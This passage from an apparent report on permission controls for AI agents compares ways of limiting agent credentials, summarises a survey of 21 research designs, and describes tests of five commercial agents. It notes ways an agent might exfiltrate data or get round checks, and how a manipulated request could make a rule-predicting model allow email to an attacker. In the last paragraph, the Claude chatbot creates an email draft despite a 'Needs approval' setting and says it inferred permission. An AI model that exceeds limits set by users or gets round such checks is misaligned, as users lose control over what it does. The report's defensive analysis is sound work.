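All three reductions come from losing `http_request`, which has a weight of 3. The percentages may understate the benefit, because severity weights don't measure what permissions can do together. Engineering's ceiling includes the database but not external email, so losing `http_request` removes an obvious way to send customer data outside the company. An agent that can run code might still find another way, which is a reason to have a separate check on the network.

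The rules blocked so many tasks because the system applied them to the whole ceiling before the task began. For example, an analyst's agent may need to look up an exchange rate on a public website. It loses `http_request` because its ceiling also includes reading uploaded files, even though this task has none. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission from the pair that blocked them.

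Checking combinations of permissions when the agent uses them should avoid most of this loss. The agent would keep both permissions until it used one of them, and the system would then block the other. Going by the dataset's labels, this check would block only one of the 57 tasks.

Noyan didn't test this version. Testing it would require a working agent and a record of the order in which it uses its permissions. In practice, agents could fail to finish more tasks than estimated, because they also use permissions they don't need. An agent that opened an uploaded file unnecessarily would lose `http_request` and might then be unable to finish its task.

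Checking for forbidden combinations only at the time of use also gives up the advantage of never issuing the credential. The agent has both credentials from the start, so the rule protects the data only if the agent can't get around the check. Noyan would therefore use the ceiling and classifier to decide which credentials to issue, and check for forbidden combinations while the agent works.

### Enforcement in 21 designs and five products

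Michael and Roesner sorted the 21 research designs in their survey by where the rules come from and how the system enforces them. Some designs fall into more than one class.

| Where the rules come from | Designs |
|---|---|
| A model predicts them from the request or other context | 7 |
| A model translates the user's instructions into rules | 4 |
| Ordinary software translates the user's choices into rules | 2 |
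| The system uses the user's rules as given | 9 |
| The system keeps no internal rules | 1 |

| How the system enforces them | Designs |
|---|---|
| Software checks actions without using a model | 12 |
| A model judges whether each action complies | 3 |
| A model writes new checking code for each request | 3 |
| A model writes the checking code once, from the rules | 1 |
| The user decides during the task | 3 |
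| Outside tool providers supply the checks | 1 |
| Nothing enforces them, so the agent has to cooperate | 1 |

The survey lists no enforcement method for Wu and colleagues' consent predictor. Of the seven designs that predict their rules, three, including Tsai and Bagdasarian's Conseca, enforce them with ordinary software. If that software works, the agent follows the predicted rules even when they are wrong. For example, if a manipulated request led Conseca's model to allow email to an attacker's address, the software would let the email through.

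Eleven designs use formal methods to specify their rules, but none has a proof that its enforcement code works correctly. Michael and Roesner think such proofs would be worth the effort, because the enforcement code is a small part of the whole system. Six of the designs don't specify what kind of attacker or failure they are meant to stop, which makes it hard to judge whether their limits are in the right place.

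From late May to early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the study and the desktop agents access to a folder. They could observe only how the products behaved, and the products may have changed since.

ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval before every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail without asking. OpenAI's Codex let users choose whether a model reviewed actions for them, but the choice applied to every tool in the session. Claude Cowork asked users to approve access to folders.

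The Claude chatbot had three settings for each tool action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". The researchers chose "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude created one without asking. According to the browser's log, the system had marked the action as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't strong evidence of the cause, but the researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unwanted draft does little harm, but the system broke a fixed limit that the user had set. The only way the researchers found to prevent this was to revoke Claude's access to the tool.
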